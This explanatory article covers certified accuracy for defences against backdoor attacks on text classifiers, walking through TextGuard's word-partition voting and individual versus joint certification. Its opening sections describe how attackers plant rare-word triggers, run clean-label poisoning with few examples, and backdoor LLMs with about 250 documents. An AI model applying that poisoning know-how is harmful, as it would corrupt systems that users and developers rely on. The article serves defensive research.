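# Certified accuracy against backdoor attacks: certifying test inputs one by one or all together

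## What is a backdoor attack, and what would a guarantee against it say?

Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for how often a machine-learning classifier gives the right answer while someone is attacking it. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the examples a classifier learns from so that a chosen word or mark will later control its output. Researchers can compute the guaranteed minimum by checking each test input separately or by checking them all together. Checking them together takes into account that the attacker has to commit to one attack for all the test inputs, so the resulting minimum is never lower and is often higher.

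A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A sentiment classifier, for instance, takes a sentence from a film review and outputs "positive" or "negative". To build one, developers collect examples to which people have already attached the right category, called the label, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match most of the labels. These examples are the training set. The developers hold back a second collection of labelled examples, the test set, to measure the program's accuracy, which is the share of new examples it labels correctly. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a defence against backdoors in text, uses a version of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences found throughout this literature, with 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences. An ordinary classifier trained on it for that paper reached an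 accuracy of 91.76%, or about 1,671 test sentences labelled correctly.

### Planting the trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label bad reviews "positive", which is then the target label. The attacker picks a trigger, such as the meaningless string "cf", inserts it into a few hundred negative sentences in the training data, and changes their labels to "positive". The developers, unaware of the change, train on all the data. Because "cf" almost always appears with the label "positive", more reliably than most words of praise do, the training algorithm learns this pattern as it would any other. The classifier still labels sentences without "cf" as it would have without the attack. Once it is in use, the attacker can add "cf" to a scathing review and the classifier will label it "positive".

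A backdoor attack can succeed with few poisoned examples. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) attacked a model trained on a larger version of SST-2, with 60,614 training examples. Fewer than 300 poisoned examples were enough to make the model classify every negative sentence containing the trigger as positive. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker poisons, was under half a percent. The idea is older than its use on text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels.

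Attackers prefer rare words as triggers because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on ordinary text, and someone would notice (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*). The triggers in that paper ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") each occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. A rare trigger is also easier for a model to link to the attacker's chosen output. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared the triggers "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" and found that the attack was more effective when the word was less frequent in the training reviews. Which words are rare depends on the data. In a collection of Enron emails "cf" was too common, so Gupta and Krishna switched to "cbfbfbfbcb".

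A trigger may consist of several words, and the trigger size is the number of distinct words in it. A trigger may also be a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause.

An attacker who changes labels in the training data risks being noticed. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", which anyone reading through the data may spot. In a mixed-label attack, the attacker accepts this risk and gives the target label to poisoned texts from any category. (If all the poisoned texts come from outside the target category, the attack is usually called "dirty-label" or "label-flipping".) In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes no labels and inserts the trigger only into texts that already carry the target label. This also suits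 an attacker who can't control the labels, as when people submit files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them.

Clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples. A positive sentence already contains words that indicate its label, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger "cf". Gupta and Krishna needed almost 3,000 clean-label examples on SST-2 to match the effect of fewer than 300 relabelled ones. On the Enron emails they needed more than 10,000, and accuracy on ordinary email fell from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop any developer would notice.

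That disadvantage has shrunk. Gupta and Krishna took the positive phrase "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy" and replaced "extravagant" with "extreme", which made an existing classifier misread it as negative. They then added the trigger "cf" and kept the correct label. Because the rest of the phrase now looks negative to the classifier, "cf" becomes the best explanation for the "positive" label, and the attack works with as little as a fifth of the poison. Kirci and Gursoy get a similar effect without rewriting anything, by putting the trigger into the texts whose labels a stand-in model predicts with the least confidence. The assumption that clean-label attacks need a lot of poison is therefore a weak basis for a defence.

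### Attacks that resemble it

Poisoning is the general name for attacks on the training stage, and most kinds need no trigger. An attacker may want to ruin a spam filter for everyone, for example. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that the usual performance measures tend to reveal it. In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier gets a few particular inputs wrong, without needing to alter those inputs. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and the input, and according to NIST no other attack in the literature requires control of both.

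In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a classifier trained on clean data and looks for a small change to one input that produces a wrong output. The swap of "extravagant" for "extreme" is itself an evasion attack, which Gupta and Krishna then reused to make poisoned training examples. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness the classifier already has, while a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and knows in advance which word will trigger it.

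An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the victim's training data. Many developers download a model that someone else has trained on a large body of text and adapt it to their own task. Kurita and colleagues tampered with the weights of such a model, and the backdoor survived the adaptation. The adapted model's confidence that a sentence about a lifeless film was "positive" rose from 0.10% to 100% once the sentence contained "cf". *RPP* (2026), which describes a method for detecting poisoned training examples, sets such attacks aside on the grounds that control over training is a strong and less practical assumption. Pei and colleagues also confine their guarantee to poisoned data, although they acknowledge that defences against tampered models have become more pressing. Their classifiers start from BERT, a downloadable language model, so the guarantee assumes that nobody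 has tampered with BERT's weights.

### What a test can establish

Two measurements describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on the ordinary test set, without triggers. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target label after the trigger is inserted, counting only inputs whose true label differs from the target label. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a drop in clean accuracy might alert the victim.

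In Pei and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, a backdoor barely changed accuracy on clean text. After a mixed-label attack at a 10% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 91.21%, against 91.76% for the classifier trained on clean data, a difference of ten sentences in 1,821. The attack success rate was 100%. Earlier text classifiers behaved similarly. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), 100 poisoned examples, a rate of 1%, produced success rates of up to about 95%, while test accuracy stayed close to the clean model's 84.5%. The success rate is rarely zero even without an attack, because classifiers make some mistakes anyway. Kurita and colleagues found that a model with no backdoor labelled 4.2% of triggered negative sentences positive.

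Running known attacks against a defence shows how well it stops those attacks, but not how well it would stop others. Pei and colleagues tested BKI, a defence that looks for words with an unusual influence on the classifier and discards the training texts containing them, on news items in four topics. Against mixed-label attacks that inserted a rare word or a fixed sentence, BKI held the success rate to 0.8%. When the attack rewrote sentences into a particular grammatical pattern, the rate was 99.8%. Someone who had run only the first two tests could reasonably have concluded that BKI solved the problem.

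An attacker who knows about the defence is worse still. Pei and colleagues tested their own method against a mixed-label attack with three-word triggers on HSOL, a collection of toxic and harmless posts. The attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 23.2% when the attacker chose the trigger words with the defence in mind. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that adaptive attackers had been considered for only about 58% of the defences. They also warn that a defence that copes with difficult attacks may not cope with easy ones. In their experiments, the 2017 patch attack still reached a success rate of 93.8% against one of the defences.

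More testing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Each test measures the damage from one attack, and the same attacker may be able to do more damage with another. Tested accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the accuracy that remains under the worst attack allowed. A proof gives a lower bound that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The two bounds can be far apart. On HSOL, with a single trigger word and mixed-label poisoning, Pei and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy on triggered posts in tests and a proved minimum of 56.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the tested version includes refinements that improve its performance but that the proof doesn't cover.

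### What a guarantee has to fix in advance

A guarantee has to begin with what the attacker may change, because no defence can hold against an attacker who may do anything. Someone free to insert unlimited words, for example, could bury a review under a different one. Pei and colleagues let the attacker insert trigger words anywhere in a text, rearrange the words already there, and relabel the poisoned training texts, while the defender keeps control of the training process. Real attacks can exceed these limits. The grammatical attack that defeated BKI uses a text generator that may also delete words or add others, and Pei and colleagues concede that this is more complicated than what their proof assumes. Their defence still reduced that attack's success rate in tests, but that result is empirical and not guaranteed by the proof.

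The guarantee also needs an attack budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. For text backdoors, the natural budget is the trigger size. Other guarantees limit the poisoning size, which is the number of training examples the attacker may add, remove or change. A guarantee stated in trigger words can hold however many clean-label texts the attacker poisons, but one stated in training examples no longer applies once the attacker exceeds the limit, even with a one-word trigger.

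It also matters whether the limit is a number or a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. These models generate text rather than classify it, so the number 250 may not apply to a sentiment classifier. Still, a tolerance of "0.1% of the training data" covers a thousand times as many poisoned examples when the training set is a thousand times larger.

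Guarantees also differ in what they ensure when the attacker stays within the budget. Some concern average accuracy and assume that test inputs statistically resemble the clean training data. *RPP* instead offers a guarantee about finding poisoned training examples. The guarantees behind certified accuracy concern individual inputs, such as a particular sentence, and ensure that no permitted attack changes the output for that input. A stable output can still be wrong, so certified accuracy, in its simplest form, counts the test inputs for which the output is both correct and provably stable.

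Most of these guarantees rely on voting. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training set into separate parts by a fixed rule, trained one model, called a base classifier, on each part, and took the most common output. Since a training example belongs to only one part, adding or removing it can affect at most one vote. If 40 of 50 base classifiers vote "positive", an attacker who can affect only five of them cannot change the result, whatever those five output. Pei and colleagues applied the same reasoning to triggers by dividing up words, so that "cf" reaches a single base classifier no matter how many texts contain it. However, each base classifier then learns from less information and makes more mistakes. The guarantees are also conservative, since they count every vote the attacker can affect as lost. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition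 Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) relaxes this assumption for attacks that only change labels. It obtains considerably stronger guarantees by calculating how much tampering each base classifier can withstand, and it needs notably few base classifiers when they are robust.

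## What exactly does certified accuracy measure?

Imagine that a researcher could run every attack the budget allows. For each one, the researcher would train the classifier on the poisoned data, put the trigger into the test inputs and write down the accuracy. The lowest figure on the list is the worst-case accuracy. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, define it for an attacker with a limited poisoning size e:

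CA(e) = the minimum, over all D\* with S(D, D\*) ≤ e, of the share of test inputs labelled correctly after training on D\*

D is the clean training set and D\* is a poisoned version of it. The poisoning size S(D, D\*) is the smallest number of additions, removals and modifications that turns D into D\*. If an attacker removes two training examples and adds three new ones, the poisoning size is three, because two of the new examples count as modifications of the removed ones and the third counts as an addition. For a backdoor attack, the test inputs already contain the trigger. If the budget is a trigger size t instead of a poisoning size, the minimum is taken over every trigger of at most t words and every permitted way of planting it.

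Nobody can find this minimum by trying every attack. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains almost 50 million two-word triggers, and for each one the attacker can choose which texts to poison and where to put the words. Each combination would require training the model again. Researchers therefore compute a number that they can prove is no higher than the minimum.

Both the minimum and the computed number are called "certified accuracy". Jia and colleagues use the term both ways in one paper. Their introduction describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy, but their formal definition makes it the minimum itself, and they then aim to derive "lower bounds of CA(e)". Pei and colleagues define it as a lower bound. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the worst accuracy under all attacks within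 the budget, but reports several values for the same classifier. The paper tests an ensemble of 50 base classifiers on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At the same budget, the ensemble's certified accuracy is 6,305, 6,410 or 6,490 images, depending on how it is calculated. The ensemble has only one true minimum, so at least two of these figures must be below it.

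The terms are clearer if "worst-case accuracy" means the minimum accuracy over all attacks within a given budget and "certified accuracy" means a computed lower bound on that minimum. A classifier then has one worst-case accuracy at each budget but can have many certified accuracies, some tighter than others. Zero is a valid lower bound for any classifier, but it gives no information about the classifier's worst-case accuracy.

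### Correct, and provably unchanged

The simplest certified accuracy counts the test inputs that are correct without the attack and provably stable under it. To check stability, researchers compute each input's certified size, the largest trigger size at which its label provably stays the same. For a voting ensemble, this depends on how far the winning label is ahead. In Pei and colleagues' version, the certified accuracy at trigger size t is

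(number of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified size is at least t) ÷ (number of test inputs)

The inputs counted in certified accuracy get the right label under every permitted attack, including the worst one, so certified accuracy can't be higher than worst-case accuracy.

When the attacker also changes labels, "without the attack" means only without the trigger. Pei and colleagues' proof compares the attacked classifier with one trained on data that contains the same wrong labels but no trigger words, so a trigger size of zero doesn't always mean that there is no attack. The wrong labels still lower certified accuracy, because fewer inputs are correct to begin with. With seven base classifiers on HSOL, certified accuracy on the harmless posts at trigger size zero is 82.9% if the attacker leaves the labels alone. It is 76.1% if 10% of the training posts receive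 the target label, "toxic", 51.5% at 20% and 39.0% at 30%. Pei and colleagues picked the posts to relabel at random, and an attacker who picked them carefully might be able to lower these figures further.

Some papers count every prediction that provably stays the same, whether or not it is correct, which gives a higher number. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, at a budget that lets the attacker reach 5% of the base classifiers, Chen and colleagues certify 8,221 predictions as unchanged when they consider each image separately. Only 6,305 of these are correct. The other 1,916 are wrong, and no attack within the budget can change them. When the attacker can reach 25% of the base classifiers, 4,229 predictions are provably unchanged and 3,884 of them are correct. The share of unchanged predictions that are wrong therefore falls from 23% to 8%, presumably because the base classifiers are more often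 right when nearly all of them agree.

Stability can be worth having for its own sake. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) gives the example of decisions about loans or parole, where people may want to know that nobody tampered with the training data to force a particular outcome. Rosenfeld writes of a stable prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". But stability is easy to get. A classifier that answers "positive" to every review is stable against any attack but useless. If half the test reviews are positive, its certified accuracy is 50% at every budget, which better describes what it can do.

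### A curve for ten sentences

Certified accuracy is a curve because the count depends on the budget. Suppose the classifier labels eight of ten test sentences correctly, and their certified sizes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. It labels the other two incorrectly, and their certified sizes are 1 and 3.

| Trigger size | Correct and stable | Certified accuracy | Stable, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
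| 0 | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 2 |

At trigger size 0, every prediction is stable, so certified accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy of 80%. At size 1, the two correct sentences with certified size 0 no longer count, which leaves six. At size 2, the three sentences with certified size 1 also drop out, leaving three. Certified accuracy can never rise as the trigger size grows, because an attacker who may use two words may also use only one. The two mislabelled sentences never count towards certified accuracy, however stable their predictions are.

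A figure of "60%" is therefore meaningless without the trigger size. Some papers still reduce the curve to one number. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports the median certified robustness, the number of changed training labels up to which half of the correctly classified inputs keep their prediction. On CIFAR-10, one type of ensemble reaches a median of 219 changed labels with ten base classifiers and 173 with 1,000. For the ten sentences, the median counted in trigger words is 1, because six of the eight correct predictions survive one word and only three survive two. It would still be 1 if the classifier had mislabelled another 80 sentences, so the median is hard to interpret without the ordinary accuracy.

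### Four numbers in a fixed order

For one classifier, one test set and one budget, the following order always holds:

individual bound ≤ joint bound ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any one attack within the budget

The individual bound is the fraction of test inputs that are both correctly classified and stable. The joint bound comes from certifying the test set as a whole, assuming the attacker must use the same attack on every input. Jia and colleagues give an example with two test inputs, both of which the classifier labels correctly. An attacker can make the classifier get either one wrong, but no attack within the budget works on both. Neither input is stable, so the individual bound is 0. Joint certification can prove that at least one input will still be classified correctly, which gives a bound of 1/2, equal to the worst-case accuracy. If someone tests the classifier with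 a weak attack that fails on both inputs, the measured accuracy is 1.

A better proof can raise the lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a more damaging attack can lower the upper bound, without any change to the classifier.

The order also helps in comparing classifiers. Rosenfeld trained classifiers to tell handwritten ones from sevens and changed some of the training labels. With 4% of the labels changed, an ordinary neural network did worse than random guessing, while the defended classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. The ordinary network's accuracy was measured in a test, so it is an upper bound on that network's worst-case accuracy, while 75% is a lower bound on the defended classifier's. The lower bound is higher than the upper bound, so the defended classifier is certainly better in the worst case. Comparing two certified accuracies wouldn't show which classifier is better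 in the worst case, because the one with the lower figure might just have a weaker proof.

### Where the term comes from

The term predates guarantees against backdoors and comes from work on evasion attacks, mostly on images, where the attacker changes only the input. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) define certified accuracy as the share of test images whose prediction is both correct and certified against changes to the image up to a chosen size. They call it a standard metric and credit it to earlier defences.

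Their own defence was the first to get a guarantee from what researchers now call randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a version in which the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on the label counts. The budget is a radius, the greatest permitted distance between the original image and the altered one, with each image treated as a list of pixel values. A radius of 1 allows the attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

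On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies of 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. These figures come from three classifiers, because the researchers chose the noise level that gave the best result at each radius. The classifier that reaches 49% at radius 0.5 has an ordinary accuracy of 67%, while the one that reaches 12% at radius 3 has an ordinary accuracy of only 44%. Anyone who uses just one of these classifiers will get a lower certified accuracy than reported at some of these radii.

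Cohen and colleagues also call the figures "approximate", because they are based on a random sample of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies of each image, the chance of wrongly certifying any particular image is at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits how large a radius the method can certify. If a classifier gives every possible image the same label, no attack can change its output, but with 100,000 copies the method can certify a radius of only about four times the noise level. Certified accuracy drops to zero beyond that radius for any classifier, even though an attack may still be impossible there.

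A method like this is conservative, so it may fail to certify an input that is safe. Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 they worked only for fairly small networks. In an evasion attack, the attacker can choose a different change for every image. The worst-case accuracy therefore equals the share of images that are correctly classified and truly stable, and an exact method finds it by checking the images one at a time. The two meanings of "certified accuracy" can coincide in that setting.

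Rosenfeld extended the idea to poisoned training data by treating the whole training process as part of the certified function, with the training set as one of its inputs. The budget is then a number of changed labels instead of a radius. The definition of certified accuracy stayed the same, but all the test predictions now depend on one poisoned training set, so the attacker can no longer choose a separate attack for each. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* can compute, for very wide neural networks, exactly how many changed labels a single prediction withstands. Even with these exact numbers, the share of correct and stable predictions can be lower than the worst-case accuracy, because the attacks that break two different predictions may be impossible to combine in one training set.

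## How is each test input certified on its own?

The certified size of a text depends on how many votes a trigger could change. In TextGuard, the method of Pei and colleagues, each trigger word can change at most one vote, because the words are divided into m groups and each base classifier takes only one group as input.

### Dividing up the vocabulary

TextGuard assigns words to groups with a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any string of characters into a random-looking number. The word's group is the remainder when that number is divided by m, plus one, which gives a group from 1 to m. The group depends only on the word, so "cf" is in the same group in every training and test text, wherever it appears.

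Dividing words into groups by position would not work. An attacker could reach several groups by putting "cf" at the start of one text and in the middle of another, and each insertion would also push the later words into different groups. Levine and Feizi avoid the same problem with training examples by assigning each one to a part based only on the example itself, so adding one doesn't move the others.

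TextGuard then sorts the words within each group into a fixed order, such as the order of their ID numbers in BERT's vocabulary. In an example from Pei and colleagues, the positive training text "good and cf solid storytelling" is split into three groups, giving the fragments "cf storytelling", "solid" and "and good". Each fragment keeps the label "positive" and goes into the training set for its group. Sorting is a precaution against attackers who use a sentence structure as the trigger, because rearranging the words of a text leaves the sorted fragments unchanged.

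The developers train one base classifier on each group's fragments, using a fixed seed. Training a neural network involves random choices, and the seed is the number the computer uses to generate them. With a fixed seed, the same training data always produces the same base classifier. Otherwise a vote might change between training runs for reasons unrelated to the attack.

To classify a new text, TextGuard divides it in the same way and gives each base classifier only the fragment for its own group. In the same illustration, a negative review containing "cf" is split into "just mess excuse cf", "a a shapeless soggy" and "dumb". The first base classifier has learned to associate "cf" with the label "positive" and may vote that way. "cf" was absent from the other two classifiers' training data and from their fragments of this review, so they vote "negative" and win two to one.

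### One trigger word, one vote

The proof compares the attacked ensemble with one trained and tested without the trigger. If a group contains no trigger word, the words that the attacker inserts all go to other groups, and sorting undoes any rearrangement, so the group's training fragments are the same in both cases. With the same seed, they produce the same base classifier. The group's fragment of the test text is also the same, so its vote is the same. Only corrupted groups, which contain a trigger word, can vote differently, and t trigger words corrupt at most t groups.

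The argument doesn't depend on how many texts are poisoned, so an attacker who puts "cf" into every training text still controls only one vote. The hash function doesn't have to be secret. Someone who knows it can choose trigger words that all fall into different groups, as the adaptive attacker in the tests on HSOL did, but the proof already allows for that.

The same argument works for data other than text. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training data as a table with one row per example and one column per feature. They divide up the columns, whereas Levine and Feizi divide up the rows. Their example is a network of sensors, where an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its reading in every training example and every test input. All of that damage reaches one base classifier, so it counts as a single corrupted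 feature.

Dividing the training set by example gives little protection against an attacker who can poison many examples. HSOL has 5,823 training posts, so poisoning 1% of them affects about 58. If these posts fall into 58 different parts, they corrupt 58 base classifiers, and Pei and colleagues calculate that a meaningful guarantee then needs at least 116 parts. Each base classifier would learn from only about 50 posts. Even 116 parts may be too few, because Levine and Feizi count a changed example as one removal plus one addition, which can affect two parts. If the trigger is a single word, TextGuard can withstand the same attack with three groups, and each of its base classifiers learns from fragments of all 5,823 posts.

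When developers divide up only the training examples, every base classifier still receives the whole test input, including the trigger. Even a base classifier trained on clean data might misclassify a bad review because someone added the word "masterpiece". *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore restricts the guarantee to triggers that would fail if nobody had poisoned the training data. TextGuard doesn't need this restriction, because the added word reaches only one base classifier.

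### From votes to a certified size

Let M_c be the number of base classifiers that vote for label c when there is no trigger, and let y be the winning label. In the worst case, the t corrupted base classifiers all voted for y before the attack and all switch to the same rival label c. The winner then has M_y − t votes and the rival has M_c + t. Each switched vote narrows the lead by two, since y loses a vote and c gains one. The winning label stays the same if, for every rival c,

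M_y − t ≥ M_c + t + I(y > c)

The last term, I(y > c), handles ties. Every label has a number (in SST-2, "negative" is 0 and "positive" is 1), and TextGuard breaks ties in favour of the smaller number. If y has the larger number, it loses ties and needs at least one more vote than c, so the term is 1. Otherwise y wins ties, and the term is 0.

Solving for t gives the certified size of a text x:

s(x) = (M_y − the largest value of M_c + I(y > c) among the rival labels) ÷ 2

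Levine and Feizi had already published this formula for training examples, with the result rounded down to a whole number. Pei and colleagues leave out the rounding, which makes no difference because an attacker can only insert a whole number of trigger words.

If the base classifiers for seven groups vote five to two for "positive", the certified size is (5 − (2 + 1)) ÷ 2 = 1, where the extra 1 is added because the rival, "negative", has the smaller label number. One trigger word can change the vote to four to three at worst, so "positive" still wins, but two can change it to three to four. If the vote had been five to two for "negative", the formula would give (5 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5, which rounds down to one word.

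The tie term had no effect there because seven votes can't split evenly between two labels. With six groups, a four-to-two vote for "negative" withstands one trigger word because "negative" wins the resulting three-to-three tie, but a four-to-two vote for "positive" withstands none.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this formula can't be improved for simple majority voting if an attacker can make corrupted base classifiers vote for any label. A different voting rule can do better when there are more than two labels, because under simple majority voting a vote for the third-place label does nothing to protect the winner. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off, in which each base classifier votes for whichever of the top two labels it rates higher. In their example with four base classifiers and three labels, this raises the number of corrupted features the prediction withstands from zero to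 one.

### From certified sizes to certified accuracy

Counting the texts that are both correct and stable, each considered alone, is called individual certification. In symbols, for n test texts, the certified accuracy at trigger size t is

CA(t) = (1 ÷ n) × the sum over all test texts of I(f(x; D(∅)) = true label) × I(s(x) ≥ t)

Here I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and f(x; D(∅)) is the label that the ensemble gives to x after training on a dataset called D(∅). Suppose an ensemble with seven groups and two labels produces these votes on 100 test sentences:

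| Base classifiers that vote correctly | Sentences | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 3 |
| 6 | 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 or fewer | 20 | Wrong label, so never counted |

Certified accuracy is 80% at trigger size 0, since 80 sentences have a correct majority. It falls to 65% at size 1, 45% at size 2, 20% at size 3 and 0% at size 4. For each sentence, the calculation assumes that the attacker corrupts the groups whose loss would harm that sentence most.

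The certified training set, D(∅), is the comparison data with the attacker's wrong labels but no trigger words. For a clean-label attack, it is the clean training set. Pei and colleagues train the ensemble on D(∅) and count its votes on clean test texts.

The changed labels have to stay in D(∅) because they reach every group. If an attacker relabels a negative review as "positive", all of its fragments carry the wrong label, and every base classifier learns from one of them. All m votes could then differ from those of an ensemble trained on clean data, even with a one-word trigger. The proof avoids this by using the same wrong labels on both sides of the comparison, so only the trigger words differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid it in their main guarantee by assuming the attacker changes no labels.

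### Choosing the number of groups

The certified size is largest when all m base classifiers agree, and even then it is at most m ÷ 2. Three groups can certify a prediction against one trigger word, five against two, and seven against three. With more trigger words than that, the attacker might control a majority of the votes, so certified accuracy is zero however good the base classifiers are. An attack of that size might still fail, but this proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

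Pei and colleagues give the limit as (m − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down. This is correct for the odd numbers of groups in their experiments. With an even number, the label that wins ties can withstand one more trigger word. For example, if "negative" wins ties and gets all six votes, the prediction withstands three trigger words, while the formula gives two.

More groups raise the limit but leave each base classifier with fewer words. The average HSOL post has 14.32 words, so each base classifier gets almost five words with three groups and about two with seven. Certifying a ten-word trigger for both labels would take 21 groups, more than there are words in the average post.

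Dividing a text also separates words that affect each other's meaning. In the SST-2 sentence "not a bad journey at all", "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". If the two words fall into different groups, no base classifier receives both. Even within a group, sorting the words loses their original order.

Weaker base classifiers cast more wrong votes, which can cancel out correct ones, so adding groups can weaken the guarantee. Levine and Feizi found this on CIFAR-10. When they divided the training images into 50 groups, the base classifiers were right 56.4% of the time on average, and at least half of the test images were correctly labelled and certified against nine added or removed training images. With 250 groups, average accuracy fell to 35.2%, and at least half of the test images were correctly labelled and certified against only five such changes. But on MNIST, an easier collection of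 handwritten digits, going from 1,200 groups to 3,000 raised the number of changes from 448 to 509, even though the base classifiers' accuracy fell from 77.0% to 49.5%.

For their tests, Pei and colleagues add two refinements that recover some of the lost context. The first gives every base classifier the whole test text in its original order. The second finds words that strongly influence an ordinary classifier in many training texts, divides only those words among the groups and gives all other words to every group. The proof can't cover either refinement, because a trigger in an undivided test text reaches every base classifier, and so does a trigger word in the training data that the search fails to flag. The refined ensemble labels "not a bad journey at all" correctly and has an accuracy of 89.3% on clean SST-2 sentences, but these results don't show how well the certified version handles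 "not".

### The same proof for named concepts

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this derivation to concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that work in two steps. The model first identifies named concepts in a picture, such as a bird's eye colour or bill shape, and then uses only those concepts to choose a label, such as the species. The trigger is a set of concepts whose values the attacker changes in some of the training examples, along with the labels.

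Lai and colleagues' defence, ConceptGuard, divides the concepts into m groups by the similarity of their descriptions, trains a base classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. Each concept belongs to one group, so t trigger concepts corrupt at most t groups, and the formula for the certified size is the same as in TextGuard. They describe the dataset on which they count the votes only as the original data "without any trigger". Since their attacker also changes labels, and the changed labels reach every group, the proof works only if that dataset contains the changed labels too.

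Grouping similar concepts together may also weaken the guarantee. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend spreading similar features across the groups, so that every base classifier gets some of each kind. For images, they give neighbouring pixels to different base classifiers, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random division. A base classifier given pixels from a bird's eyes but none from its bill is likely to make more mistakes than one given some of both.

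In their main experiments, Lai and colleagues use a 20-concept trigger against four groups on a collection of bird photographs, and a 17-concept trigger against six groups on one of other animals. The defence can certify at most two trigger concepts with four groups and three with six, so its proof covers only triggers far smaller than those tested. It still lowered the attack success rate, on the birds from 44.7% to 11.6% for the simpler of two attacks.

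## How does certifying the whole test set together raise the bound?

Individual certification is safe, but it lets the attacker corrupt a different group for each review, which no real attacker can do. Suppose an ensemble of three base classifiers labels three reviews correctly, each by two votes to one. To check whether each review is stable, a researcher assumes that the attacker corrupts a group that voted correctly on it, and this group may be different for each review. A real attacker has to choose the trigger before the developers train the classifier. If the trigger is "cf" and "cf" belongs to group 2, the attacker controls only group 2's vote on every review. The attack achieves nothing on a review that group 2 already got wrong.

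Pei and colleagues point out that the corrupted groups should be the same no matter how many test texts there are, and use this to prove a higher certified accuracy for the same ensemble. They call the method joint certification, a term Jia and colleagues had used for a classifier that labels each input by a vote among nearby training examples.

### Choosing the corrupted groups first

In individual certification, researchers find the groups whose loss would most harm each text, whereas in joint certification they check how losing the same set of groups would affect all the texts. Let Γ be a set of t groups that the trigger words might fall into. For each possible Γ, researchers count the test texts that stay correct even if the attacker controls every vote in Γ. The jointly certified accuracy is the lowest of these counts divided by the number of test texts.

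To decide whether a text stays correct, Pei and colleagues work out the worst possible vote. As before, M_c is the number of votes for label c without a trigger, and y is the winning label. If the attacker controls the groups in Γ, then y keeps at least

M_y − (number of groups in Γ that voted for y)

and a rival label c ends up with at most

M_c + (number of groups in Γ that did not vote for c)

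Put differently, y keeps its votes from outside Γ, while c has its own votes from outside Γ plus all t votes inside. The text survives Γ if, for every rival c,

M_y − (groups in Γ that voted for y) ≥ M_c + (groups in Γ that did not vote for c) + I(y > c)

The last term handles ties as in individual certification. The earlier inequality differs only in using t for both counts, as though every corrupted group had voted for y.

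Individual certification assumes that every trigger word cuts label y's lead over label c by two votes, which is often too pessimistic. The lead shrinks by two only if the corrupted group voted for y. It shrinks by one if the group voted for some third label, and it doesn't change if the group already voted for c.

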